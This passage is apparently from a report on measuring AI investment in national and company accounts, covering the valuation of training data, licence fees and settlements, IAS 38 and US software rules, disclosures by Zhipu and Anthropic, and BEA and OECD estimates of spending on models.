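The German office also calculated experimental stocks of data using service lives of 2, 5 and 10 years and three depreciation patterns. The service life affected the results far more than the pattern did. Donado, Kuckelkorn and colleagues describe the work as a workshop report in *Daten als eigenständiges Vermögensgut in den Volkswirtschaftlichen Gesamtrechnungen* and discuss its limits alongside a possible method.

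The ranges are wide because the method multiplies several uncertain numbers. If the time share and the mark-up could each be a third too high or too low, the highest estimate of investment is four times the lowest before anyone has chosen a service life. Investment estimates would benefit most from better evidence on time. Japan's Cabinet Office surveyed about 30,000 workers in data-related occupations and found that 28 percent entered or recorded data, spending on average a quarter of their working time on it. Such surveys measure hours, though they rely on workers' memory.

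### Cost and value in AI training data

These national estimates cover every payroll clerk and customer database in a country, so they are not very informative about AI training data. Applying the same method to a single lab shows where cost is and isn't a reasonable guide to value.

Text that a lab collects from the open web probably belongs in the data class, because the lab accesses pages, records their contents in digital form and uses the result in production. The task team expects most photos, videos and emails to fall outside the class, though it notes that developers increasingly train AI on images and sound. Suppose 20 engineers earning 300,000 each spend half their time collecting and filtering the text. Their labour costs 3 million and the text itself is free, so with the 2.46 multiplier the dataset is worth 7.4 million.

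The national accounts are meant to record what an asset would sell for, which can be far less than what its owner gains from using it. This is why 7.4 million looks so low for a dataset that a frontier model could not exist without. No buyer would pay much more than that for a collection it could assemble itself at the same cost. The figure becomes seriously wrong if websites later block crawlers, because competitors can then no longer reproduce the old collection. Its price may rise many times over while its recorded value keeps falling according to the depreciation schedule.

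Statistics Canada illustrates the same problem with a hypothetical company that values its shopping data at $5 million on its books. An app developer finds a new use for the data and pays $200 million for them. The agency concluded that statisticians would need to revalue data in such cases, but it did not attempt this in its own estimates.

Logs of users' conversations with a chatbot are probably undervalued even more. They accumulate as a by-product of the service, like the cashier's sales records, so the method captures little beyond the wages of the staff who clean and organise them. But a competitor without those users cannot collect the same conversations at any price. Cost is therefore a worse guide to value for logs than for ordinary web text, although both are cheap to gather.

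Cost can also exceed value. Suppose a lab spends 50 million on difficult mathematics problems with expert solutions, and six months later a competitor publishes an equally good set for free. The lab's set may still be useful, but hardly anyone would pay for it. At a depreciation rate of 33 percent, the accounts would still show 33.5 million after a year.

Paid human feedback fits the method better in principle, because the lab pays for each rating or sample answer and can stop buying when another would not be worth its price. National statistics would still miss much of this feedback. If a doctor spends some evenings grading a chatbot's medical answers, labour statistics still classify them as a doctor, and the task team assumes in its list that doctors spend 2 percent of their time producing data. If the raters live abroad, their wages do not appear in the country's labour statistics, and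 their work enters the estimate only if statisticians can identify it within imports of computer services.

Synthetic data, which developers generate with one model to train another, fit worst. Model-generated text is not obviously a record of any phenomenon, so statisticians might prefer to treat the cost of generating it as part of the cost of the new model. If they count it as data, a method that starts from wages will miss most of the spending. For example, a lab that spends 1 million on staff and 20 million on computing would show an asset of about 2.5 million. The multiplier assumes that pay makes up about 40 percent of the value of output, as in the task team's example industries, but here pay is less than 5 percent of the cost.

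Surveying labs directly would be more accurate than further work on the occupation list. The task team suggests contacting large data producers, though mainly to learn how to word survey questions. Relatively few companies train frontier models, so statisticians could ask each one what it spent on licences, human feedback, collecting text and generating synthetic data.

### Do licences and settlements reveal a price?

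Licence fees are the closest thing to a market price for training data, but their treatment in the accounts depends on the contract, even when the data are the same. Suppose a publisher sells a lab exclusive rights to a digital archive that qualifies as a data asset, for 60 million. If both are companies in the same country and sector, the lab's purchase offsets the publisher's sale and total investment does not change. If the publisher instead sells copies to four labs at 20 million each, and each lab uses its copy for several years, investment rises by 80 million under the task team's rules. If the contracts allow only a limited use, such as training one model, the fees are more likely to be payments for a service.

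The fee is also an imperfect measure of the data's value. A payment of 20 million shows what one lab will pay for access that its competitors can also buy, while the archive's value to the publisher depends on all the fees it can expect. Besides training, the contract may cover future articles, the right to show extracts to users, and protection from being sued. If courts decided that training required no permission, the part of the fee that paid for legal protection would disappear, even though the text was the same. The task team concluded that data are too varied, and their value too dependent on context, for one dataset's price to be a guide to others. That seems right for archives, though a fee is still good evidence of what the lab spent.

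A legal settlement is weaker evidence of a dataset's value. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* in The Rio Times (November 2026). The parties were negotiating over past conduct under the threat of a trial, so this sum is not the price of the books as training data. US copyright law allows courts to award damages for each infringed work without proof of what a licence would have cost, so the sum at risk can be far larger than any fee the authors could have charged.

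Whether part of a settlement counts as buying data should depend on what the developer receives. If the developer gains the right to keep using the works, part of the payment resembles a licence fee. If it is only released from further claims, statisticians would more naturally record a transfer, meaning a payment with no good or service in return. Adding the whole $1.5 billion to the dataset's value would make the data look more valuable because the developer had obtained them unlawfully. To value the same collection at cost, statisticians would do better to estimate the cost of buying and scanning the books.

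## How do company accounts treat training costs?

Statisticians who value models and datasets by what they cost need figures from companies, whose accounts follow different rules from the national accounts. The 2025 SNA treats most of the cost of training a model as investment, but a lab will usually record the same cost in its own accounts as an expense for the year.

The accounts of Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, show the result. At the end of June 2026 the company had only RMB68 million of intangible assets, compared with RMB855 million of property, plant and equipment. It had spent RMB2,131 million (about $317 million) on research and development in the previous six months, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), issued under its new name, Z.AI.

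### Three sets of US rules

US companies expense research and development costs as they incur them. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the US rules, adopted this treatment in 1974, largely because the benefits of research were uncertain and hard to trace to particular spending. Equipment is an exception if the company could use it for something else later. A chip can run another job when an experiment ends, so it goes on the balance sheet, and its depreciation becomes part of the research expense. The weights that the experiment produces stay off the balance sheet, mainly because the company has already expensed the cost of producing them.

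Software has its own accounting rules, which depend on how customers get it. If customers can take a copy and run it on their own machines, the developer follows the rules for software for sale. It expenses its costs until it has established "technological feasibility", usually with a detailed program design or a working version, and capitalises the remaining costs up to release. A working version of a model exists only near the end of training, so little cost remains to capitalise.

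A program that customers can only use over the internet, like most chatbots, normally counts as internal-use software. The accounting rules for such software date from 1998 and, as Grant Thornton explains, were written on the assumption that firms developed software in a fixed sequence of stages. Firms expensed the cost of comparing options at the early stage, capitalised most of the cost of building and testing the program, and expensed its upkeep. Labs move back and forth between experiments, training and testing, so it is hard to say which stage they are in.

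In September 2025 the FASB abolished the stages. Firms will instead capitalise costs once management has authorised the project and committed the funding, and completion is probable, according to RSM's *FASB modernizes the accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025). KPMG's *FASB issues final ASU on software cost accounting* (2026) describes one aim as treating software sold as an online service more like software sold by licence. The change takes effect for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027 and, according to Schneider Downs, does not change the rules for external-use software.

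The amendment will probably bring few frontier models onto balance sheets. A project fails the new test while its development remains significantly uncertain, for instance because it depends on unproven technology and the firm has not yet resolved the uncertainty by coding and testing. A frontier training run seems clearly to fail, since the lab cannot be sure beforehand what the model will be able to do. A bank that adapts an existing model to sort its customers' letters faces much less uncertainty. The new rule could therefore lead some AI users to record modest projects as assets, while the models those projects are built on stay off balance sheets.

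### The six tests in IAS 38

Companies listed in Hong Kong, the European Union and many other places report under international standards set by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Its standard on intangibles, IAS 38, divides a project into a research phase and a development phase. A company expenses everything in the research phase. In the development phase it must capitalise its costs from the date when it can demonstrate all of the following:

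- completing the asset is technically feasible;
- the company intends to complete the asset and use or sell it;
- it is able to use or sell the asset;
- the asset will probably generate economic benefits, for example because a market for it exists;
- the company has the technical, financial and other resources to finish;
- it can measure the spending on the asset reliably.

A well-funded lab could easily show that it intends to finish a model and has the money to do so, and its records of computing time would help it measure the cost. Technical feasibility and probable benefits are harder to show before the training run ends. If a company cannot separate research from development, it must treat the whole project as research. It also cannot later capitalise costs it has already expensed, even if the model succeeds.

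The table shows how these rules apply to the hypothetical model from the earlier example, which cost 1,000, including 350 for the final run, post-training and evaluation.

| Rule | Asset | Expense |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 SNA | 950 | 50 |
| US rules, treated as research | 0 | 1,000 |
| US rules, software for sale, feasible once post-training ends | 30 | 970 |
| US rules as amended, internal-use software, completion probable before the final run | 350 | 650 |
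| IAS 38, tests met before the final run | 350 | 650 |
| IAS 38, tests not met before release | 0 | 1,000 |

The two middle figures of 350 are on the high side, because they assume that the lab could show in advance that the final run would succeed.

The IASB is reviewing IAS 38, but any change is some way off, as the project's next milestone is only to decide its direction. On 19 November 2026, twelve of the board's thirteen members agreed to start work on better disclosure and on a targeted review of when companies should recognise intangible assets, according to the IASB's *Intangible Assets* (2026). The board will first examine whether parts of the recognition rules are failing to work as intended. It is also using test cases to update the definition of an intangible asset. Earlier feedback to the IASB showed limited support for exploring wider recognition, so better disclosure looks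 more likely than wider recognition.

### When a company buys the technology

When a company buys another business, however, it must record that business's identifiable assets on its own balance sheet at fair value, including technology that the seller had expensed while developing it. US rules are similar and also cover research that the acquired business has not finished.

Zhipu made such a purchase in June 2026, when it paid RMB291.9 million for 60 percent of XCore Sigma, a Beijing company that develops AI infrastructure. The deal added RMB22.5 million of intangible assets to Zhipu's books. Without it, Zhipu's intangible assets would have fallen by about RMB6 million over the half-year, despite more than RMB2 billion of research spending. If Zhipu's own engineers had developed the same technology, the company would probably have recorded most of the cost as a research expense.

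Zhipu recorded most of the price, RMB244.4 million, as goodwill, which is the amount by which the price exceeds the buyer's share of the identifiable assets. The goodwill was nearly eleven times the value of the intangibles. It covers whatever else Zhipu was paying for, such as an experienced team and the hope of future profits, so even a purchase reveals little about the price of the technology itself.

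The national accounts treat a purchase of shares as a financial transaction, so the XCore deal adds nothing to investment. Any technology the company had developed should already have been counted when the company paid to develop it.

### What have AI developers disclosed?

Zhipu has published the fullest accounts among the developers considered here. The figures below combine its interim results with its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its former name, Knowledge Atlas Technology.

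| RMB million | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 312 | 724 | 954 |
| Research and development expenses | 2,195 | 3,180 | 2,131 |
| Intangible assets, end of period | 50 | 51 | 68 |
| Property, plant and equipment, end of period | 866 | 656 | 855 |
| Prepayments for computing and other items, end of period | 127 | 116 | 1,244 |

Zhipu spent RMB7.5 billion on research over these two and a half years, and its intangible assets at the end were less than 1 percent of that, so it expenses nearly all the cost of its models.

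The last row of the table shows an oddity of this treatment. Computing that Zhipu has paid for but not yet used is an asset, because the supplier still owes Zhipu the service. Once Zhipu uses it to train a model, the asset becomes an expense.

The accounts do not show how much of Zhipu's research expense went on training, but at least 77 percent of it went on something other than pay in the first half of 2026. That figure assumes that every employee worked only on research, and it counts all RMB482 million that Zhipu paid its workforce, including shares. Zhipu attributes the growth in its research expense to model training, so rented computing is probably the largest part of the expense.

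Whether a company leases computing equipment or buys computing as a service also affects its reported capital expenditure. In 2024 Zhipu mostly leased its equipment and included the leases in its capital expenditure of RMB462 million. In 2025 it mostly bought computing as a service. Its capital expenditure fell by 84 percent to RMB75 million while its research expenses rose by 45 percent, so capital expenditure alone would give the false impression that Zhipu was cutting back.

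MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has gone further with a "light-asset" strategy. Its prospectus says it has no training clusters of its own, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. The balance sheet of a company like this may include neither chips nor a model.

In October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document that a company must publish before listing its shares in the United States. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but little of it came from training. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the loss came from revaluing notes the company had issued, as its share value rose, and that cash flow in the first half of the year was positive. The operating loss for 2025, which excludes such financial items, was a little over $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold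 revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. A promise to buy future services is generally neither an asset nor a liability until the supplier delivers, so a company's largest decisions about computing may appear only in the notes to its accounts. Suppliers' filings sometimes show the size of a deal. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement to supply Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, whereas Google and Amazon include their larger deals in broader totals. None of these amounts is split between training and inference.

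Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to list next year, which would allow a comparison between two large labs under the same rules.

### From the ledger to GDP

Expensing a training run in a company's accounts does not by itself keep it out of GDP. The run in the first example cost 100, of which 60 went on rented computing and 40 on salaries. The lab's accountants enter all 100 as a research expense. A statistical office later surveys the lab on its research spending in the country that year. Some surveys, including the American one, also cover how much of the research concerned AI. If the lab reports 100, statisticians add about 100 to research investment.

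A company's treatment of training costs affects the statistics when the person filling in the survey copies a figure from the accounts. Suppose a lab that reports under IAS 38 spends 100, capitalises 70 of it, and charges 10 of depreciation on earlier models to research. Its published research expense is 100 − 70 + 10 = 40. If the lab reports 40 in the survey, the statistics miss 60 of investment. Capitalising more of its model spending could therefore reduce a company's recorded investment. Brookings warns that valuing assets by their costs "inherits accounting conventions", and this is one example.

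The run may also fall outside the survey because the lab regards it as a routine product update, not research. The software estimate should then include it, but that estimate usually starts from wages, so it misses much of the computing costs, as it would for synthetic data. If statisticians count half of the 40 in salaries and apply the task team's multiplier of 2.46, they record 49. The gap could be large. Applying the same multiplier to the pay of Zhipu's whole workforce gives RMB1,186 million, little more than half of what the company spent on research.

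The opposite error occurs if the lab reports the full 100 as research and statisticians do not remove its engineers from the software estimate.

| What happens to a run that costs 100 | Recorded investment |
|---|---|
| The survey captures it and statisticians remove the overlap with software | 100 |
| The lab copies its research expense after capitalising part of the run | 40 |
| The survey misses it and the software estimate captures part of it | 49 |
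| The survey and the software estimate both count it | 149 |

Double counting can also occur when a lab owns its chips. The research expense in its accounts already includes depreciation on the chips. If the lab leaves that depreciation in its survey answer and statisticians add their own estimate, they count it twice in the model's cost. International groups can cause a similar problem because their published accounts combine subsidiaries around the world. If an American parent and its British subsidiary both report a training run that the subsidiary carried out, both countries count it.

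Tax rules can encourage firms to classify costs as research. China, for example, lets companies deduct an extra 100 percent of qualifying research spending from taxable income. But tax claims are a poor substitute for a survey. The tax effect of Zhipu's extra deduction fell from RMB305 million in 2024 to RMB139 million in 2025, even though its reported research expense rose 45 percent.

When statisticians measure output and income, they exclude gains and losses from changes in the value of financial instruments, so they would exclude nearly all of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss.

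### Should companies capitalise their models?

One argument for capitalising training costs is that it would make companies easier to compare. At present, a lab that buys a competitor records the acquired technology as an asset, while a lab that develops equally good technology itself records a large expense. Investors also cannot tell from a single research figure how much of the spending will support future sales. Zhipu's management describes the data it generates for training as a "reusable capital asset that spans generations", but that asset is hard to find in its accounts. Leaving assets out also raises a company's apparent return on capital, which affects measures of market power.

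The main objection to capitalising training costs is that it gives managers too much discretion. Suppose a lab spends 1,000 evenly over a year on one model. If its managers decide after three months that the model has passed the tests in IAS 38, they capitalise the remaining 750, but if they decide this after nine months, they capitalise only 250. The earlier date raises the year's profit by 500 before depreciation, although the lab has the same model and the same cash in both cases. Managers preparing to sell shares would have a reason to choose the earlier date, and an auditor would find it hard to prove them wrong.

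It is also unclear what the asset would be. Zhipu released six versions of GLM in about eleven months, and it says the latest, GLM-5.3, differs from GLM-5.2 only in the amount of post-training. If Zhipu had capitalised GLM-5.2, it would have had to decide whether GLM-5.3 replaced that asset or improved it. Treating it as a replacement could lead to a large write-off within months of release, while treating it as an improvement could keep old training costs on the books for years.

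The objections to putting a value on the balance sheet seem stronger for frontier models than for ordinary software, because that value depends so much on when managers declare success. These objections don't apply to telling investors what the company spent. A note in the accounts that divided research spending into staff, training runs, data and other costs would let investors make their own adjustments, and statisticians could check survey answers against it. Labs might resist this, since competitors could use the figure for training runs to estimate the size of a lab's next model.

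## What do statistical agencies record today?

The United States already counts research and software as investment, so at least part of what an American lab spends on a model should be counted in GDP, but no line in the US accounts shows how much. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), who all work at BEA, describe how the agency treats such spending in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*. They "do not view AI itself as an asset type". In their view, a firm that develops or adopts AI invests in assets the agency already recognises, mainly research, software and equipment.

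The 2025 SNA also places AI within an existing class, software, but encourages countries to report it separately within that class. The BEA economists wrote in January 2025, before the United Nations adopted that edition, and were not speaking for the agency.

### Three transactions in the US accounts

In the paper's first example, a telephone company pays a software firm $100 for a customer service program with AI built in. The software firm buys $20 of inputs such as rent and electricity, so it adds $80 of value and its suppliers add the other $20. BEA records the $100 as business investment in software, and GDP rises by $100. The AI may be the main reason for the purchase, but BEA does not record its value separately.

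In the second example, the telephone company makes the program itself with its existing resources. BEA records $50 of research investment for developing the AI and $50 of software investment for building the program around it. GDP again rises by $100, all of it in the company's operating surplus, because the company pays no extra wages and makes no extra purchases.

This is the closest of the three to a lab training its own model. Here the BEA economists count the development of the AI as research, whereas the SNA classifies the AI system itself as software. Total investment is the same either way, but the asset would usually stay on the books longer as research.

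In the third example, a software firm pays $25 to rent an AI code generator for three months, then writes a program that it sells for $100. BEA treats the $25 as intermediate consumption. The AI provider adds $25 of value, the software firm adds $75, and GDP rises by $100. If the licence had run for more than a year, the firm could have recorded it as an asset, and GDP would have risen by $125. Highfill and colleagues warn against treating $25 as the value of the AI in the finished program. Any gain from time the tool saved would be part of the software firm's surplus, where nobody could separate it from other profit.

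Wasshausen and another BEA official, Vipin Arora, add an example in *New Approaches to Characterize Industries*, a volume edited by Orrell (2025). A telephone company pays a consultant $15 for advice on using AI, then builds a program worth $65. Only the $65 counts as investment, although the company might regard both amounts as the cost of one project.

BEA's investment statistics identify data centres more clearly than the AI models they house. BEA (2025) gave data centres their own category in its detailed tables on investment in structures, starting with the September 2025 update. None of the changes listed in BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) would create a similar line for AI software or research.

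Economists outside the agency therefore have to assemble their own totals. Axios reports that three Federal Reserve economists combined spending on software, data centres, power infrastructure and computing equipment. They estimated that it added about 0.73 of a percentage point to first-quarter growth of 2.1 percent at an annual rate. The obstacles they named to a precise figure included the lack of a dedicated line and the high import content of the equipment.

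### Inferring AI's effects from industry data

BEA has also looked for AI through its effects on the industries that use it. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) used Census Bureau surveys to rank 19 sectors by the share of companies that reported using AI, and called the top quarter "AI intensive". To qualify, a sector needed only about 7 percent of its companies to report some use in 2022, and testing AI counted as use.

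The economists then compared how 38 measures changed after 2021 in the 11 AI-intensive industries within those sectors and in 50 other industries. Compared with the others, the AI-intensive industries shifted employment towards workers under 25 and workers without a bachelor's degree, though the relative hourly pay of both groups fell. The table shows multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in inputs doesn't explain.

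| Multifactor productivity growth, percent a year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 0.75 | 2.01 | +1.26 |
| Other industries | 0.47 | −0.41 | −0.88 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 2.15 |

In the baseline result, heavy AI use is associated with a statistically significant productivity gain of about 2.1 percentage points a year. The AI-intensive industries also used less labour and fewer purchased services than the comparison predicted. But about two-fifths of the 2.1 points comes from a fall in productivity growth in the other industries. The method attributes the whole difference to AI on the assumption that everything else, including the recovery from the pandemic, affected both groups equally.

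Highfill and Samuels then ranked the sectors by their use of AI in 2018 to identify early adopters. This changed only one of the five AI-intensive sectors, replacing education with finance and insurance, but the estimated gain fell by more than half, to 0.9 points, and was no longer statistically significant. A result this sensitive to one sector is weak evidence about AI, and the economists themselves call their findings preliminary. The estimate that AI saves labour is more robust, since it appeared under both rankings.

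Missing capital could also distort the productivity figure, because if the accounts leave out a model or data centre, its contribution to an industry's output is counted as multifactor productivity. The AI-intensive group includes the information sector, which contains software publishers, and the economists did not try to separate producers of AI from users. Some of the apparent gain from using AI could therefore be a return on unrecorded models.

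### What data could fill the gap?

BEA's product categories vary widely in detail. The agency tracks three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but has no category solely for AI, so it would need to divide existing categories to produce an official AI figure. Highfill and colleagues reviewed the sources that might help it do this.

| Source | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
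| National Science Foundation survey of business research | 2,590 companies reported spending on AI research in 2019, the first year it asked | The AI questions have not been consistent since |
| Annual Business Survey | About 0.5 percent of private firms said they sold AI technologies in 2016–18 | Counts sellers, not the value of sales, and has not asked consistently |
| Occupational employment and wage statistics | Jobs and pay for data scientists, software testers and database architects | Includes work unrelated to AI |
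| Company filings | Revenue of large producers such as Nvidia | May not separate US from foreign production |
| Trade statistics | Imports and exports of semiconductors | Mix AI chips with other chips |
| Private market data | Revenue from AI hardware, software and services | Can be expensive |

The research survey looks the most promising for models, because BEA already uses it to estimate research investment. The number of companies alone is not very informative, since a company that spends $10,000 counts as much as one that spends $10 billion. But if the survey asked for annual AI spending, BEA could split an existing investment figure instead of building a new one. The resulting figure would still exclude training runs that labs classify as product development.

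Occupational data are less useful for estimating AI production. In 2025 Highfill and colleagues suggested that the data might set an upper limit on such estimates, but in *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP* (2026), a summary of their work, they suggested using the data only as a comparison. The change makes sense for AI labs such as Zhipu, where pay is a small part of research spending.

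The industry categories also matter more than they did in 2025. Carollo, Crane and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable share of the US software industry's gross output. Figures for that industry increasingly combine these companies with other software companies, which have very different costs.

### An AI satellite account

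A satellite account would bring these sources together without changing headline GDP. BEA already publishes such accounts for subjects that cut across industries. For example, it found that the marine economy made up 1.8 percent of GDP in 2022. Highfill and colleagues describe three steps for building one:

1. Choose the product categories that belong to the subject.
2. Estimate what share of each category is relevant, usually with outside data.
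3. Trace those shares through the accounts to find the value added, output, jobs and pay involved.

Suppose software publishers sell $500 billion of products and outside data suggest that AI accounts for 8 percent of those sales. The account would include $40 billion of AI software, and BEA would use its data on the industry's costs to estimate value added and employment. The economists suggest starting with chip manufacturing, software, computer and data services, and research. They also see a case for including data centre construction.

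An account like this would show how much AI the country produces in a year but not how much model capital it owns, because none of the three steps estimates a stock. Estimating a stock would require separate figures for spending on models that last more than a year, along with a service life and a price index. BEA has already done this work for another new asset, the data that firms produce themselves. *Toward Economics Statistics On* includes estimates of investment, depreciation and stocks for this data by industry.

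Highfill and colleagues list what a satellite account would need but do not estimate its cost. The agency would have to dedicate economists, computer specialists and administrators to the account, probably buy private data, and perhaps hire outside experts. If each member of a ten-person team cost $200,000 a year, including overheads, the staff alone would cost $2 million a year. Congress or other agencies usually fund official satellite accounts, and a new account often takes years to develop.

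Funding may be hard to find, even though the sum is modest. Nancy Potok reports in Orrell's volume that, as of 2023, the statistical agencies had received no money specifically for standard methods of measuring AI's economic effects. Since January 2025 they have also lost staff and contracts. Existing accounts can go without updates too. The latest digital economy account estimates on BEA's *Digital Economy* page are dated December 2023 and run only to 2022.

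In June 2026 BEA (2026) promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy, covering activities such as data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. BEA now says it released them during the year. Of these activities, algorithm development is the closest to the cost of making models. Including construction and energy makes the scope broader than the BEA economists had suggested starting with, so readers could learn little about models from a single total.

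### The OECD's estimates for Europe

The OECD published the most detailed international estimates of AI investment with the European Commission in September 2025. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) starts with official totals for spending on items such as software, computers, research and specialists' pay, then multiplies each total by an "AI intensity coefficient", a share meant to represent AI.

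To estimate AI investment in software and hardware, the method multiplies total investment by a coefficient, the number of AI patents divided by the number of patents in information and communication technology. If a country's firms invest €50 billion in software and the ratio is 20 percent, €10 billion counts as AI investment. Other coefficients use university places and courses, scientific publications, or AI's share of all patents.

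The result for the EU in 2023 was €257 billion, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion.

| Category | € billion | Investment under the 2025 SNA? |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, including specialists' pay | 105.3 | No, except as a cost of making software, data or research |
| Data, software and equipment | 95.4 | Yes |
| Research and development | 33.4 | Yes |
| Brands, design and organisation | 22.9 | Mostly no |

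Only about half the total would therefore count as investment in the national accounts. Software and databases, the item most likely to contain trained models, come to €67 billion. The total probably also counts some costs twice, because it includes the full pay of AI specialists, about €101 billion, and official figures for in-house software and research also consist largely of salaries.

AI patents and information technology patents are defined separately, so the ratio of AI patents to information technology patents can exceed 100 percent. In one country it reached 133 percent, and the method would then assign more to AI software than the country spent on all software. If a country has no AI patents, the method assigns it no AI investment in software or equipment. The estimate for data, software and equipment fell in 2023, when generative AI was spreading quickly, largely because AI's share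 of patents had declined.

Fonteneau and colleagues obtained the published range by raising and lowering the coefficients according to how much they varied between countries, so the range does not capture the uncertainty about whether patents are a good guide to spending. Replacing some of the patent ratios with averages that include other indicators lowered the EU total by only 6 percent, but it changed the figures for several countries considerably. An earlier estimate from the Commission's own research centre put EU investment in AI at €12.7 billion to €16 billion in 2020. Three years of growth could hardly account for the gap between that and €257 billion, so most of the gap probably reflects different definitions and methods.

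For research, software and equipment alone, the method gives €314 billion for the United States, €129 billion for the EU, €28 billion for Britain and €24 billion for Canada. The United States would still lead even if the estimates contained considerable error, though the economists caution that patent rules differ between countries.

These figures show the rough scale of AI spending, but they would be a poor way to track models. If an AI lab spends an extra €1 billion on training models and the whole amount enters its country's software total, a ratio of 20 percent adds only €200 million to measured AI investment. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* describes plans to update the estimates for 2024 and 2025 and to refine the coefficients.

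### When will countries adopt the 2025 SNA?

The IMF's *SNA and BPM Implementation Plan* (2026) gives 2029–30 as the target for countries to adopt the new standard. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates of AI investment under it by then, and tentative figures from the most advanced statistical offices earlier. Countries are at different stages in their plans.

- **United States.** BEA is preparing to count data as an asset. It made earlier changes of this kind in comprehensive updates, most recently in September 2023. If it keeps to intervals of about five years, the next would come around 2028.
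- **Canada.** New SNA concepts usually enter the accounts through occasional comprehensive revisions, according to Statistics Canada's *Latest Developments in the Canadian Economic Accounts*.
- **United Kingdom.** The Office for National Statistics (ONS) had not settled its plans by March 2025, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025). In June 2025 the ONS said it would work to bring the new standard into its headline statistics.
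- **European Union.** Member states follow the European System of Accounts, which is part of EU law, so the EU has to change its own rules before they can switch together. The general target of 2029–30 is the best guide to timing.

Britain may have figures for AI before it adopts the standard. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* sets out ONS's approach to compiling an account much like the one the BEA economists describe.

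Adopting the standard will not produce good figures immediately. The US update of September 2023 took its detailed benchmarks from the 2017 Economic Census, according to Arora and Wasshausen. With a similar delay, an update in 2028 would use an industry census from 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

### Proposals in Washington

US proposals have concentrated on jobs. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls on BEA, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effect on the labour market. The plan and two bills would coordinate this work through an AI Workforce Research Hub, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Goldschlag's summary of that report names two legislative proposals on measurement, Senator Jim Banks's AI Workforce PREPARE Act and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which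 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated as a discussion draft. Both were still proposals in June 2026, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

Goldschlag makes eleven recommendations, including AI questions in the Annual Business Survey every year and more data-sharing agreements between labs and statistical agencies. None of them specifically covers collecting data on what models cost or how long they last. Data-sharing agreements could provide these data, but Goldschlag wants them mainly to show which businesses use AI and how those businesses perform. Brookings goes further, proposing a cross-agency task force and, in the medium term, national and satellite accounts that identify AI-related capital separately.

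On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and BEA is updating its communications accordingly. Highfill and Samuels had recommended that surveys keep the same definition of AI from year to year. If the new term appears in questionnaires, the answers may not be comparable with earlier ones, because a company that reports using AI might well say it does not use super intelligence.

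## How much is being invested in models?

Figures for AI investment can refer to spending on chips and data centres, spending on training and research, or the value of the resulting models. Spending on chips and data centres is the easiest to observe. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the capital expenditure of eight large technology companies at more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, much of it for data centres. Developers use this equipment to make models, and the cost of using it becomes part of their spending on training and research. A finished model may be worth much more or much less than it cost.

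### From electricity to dollars

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate what the United States spends on computing for training and research. They start with electricity, because the amount of computing that a given mix of chips does is roughly proportional to the power it uses. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a projection of the electricity that AI data centres in the country use.
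2. Work out how many hours the chips run, using the power needs of each type of chip and its share of the chips installed.
3. Multiply the hours for each type by an hourly rental price.
4. Assign half of the total to inference and half to research, which includes training runs, experiments and generating synthetic data.

Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts all year, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. The building holds about 71,000 chips, which run for a combined 626 million hours over the year. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, their computing is worth $1.25 billion, and the method assigns half of that, $626 million, to research. The rental price applies even if the company owns the chips, much as national accounts assign a rent to owner-occupied homes.

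The table shows the results for the whole country, with two alternative splits added.

| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI computing | 36.9 | 90.5 | 219.2 |
| Research and training at 50 percent | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| Research and training at 40 percent | 14.8 | 36.2 | 87.7 |
| Research and training at 60 percent | 22.2 | 54.3 | 131.5 |

The equal split is an assumption based on anecdotal accounts, and each percentage point of it represents $2.2 billion in 2025. The growth estimate also depends on the split staying constant. Research spending rose 5.9-fold between 2023 and 2025 if its share did not change, 4-fold if its share fell from 60 to 40 percent, and 8.9-fold if its share rose from 40 to 60 percent.

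The total is uncertain too. The electricity projections date from 2024, so the figure for 2025 depends on a forecast. Korinek and McKelvey also hold the rental price of each type of chip constant and use the lowest contract price they can find, since large customers usually negotiate long-term deals. As a check, they made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales and found that the two agreed after allowing for the difference in coverage. The agreement is only modest support, because spending in the worldwide estimate grew 291 percent in 2024, twice the rate in the American estimate.

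### How do labs divide their computing?

Company disclosures suggest that AI developers spend more than half of their computing budgets on research. The 2025 figures below come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's use of computing.

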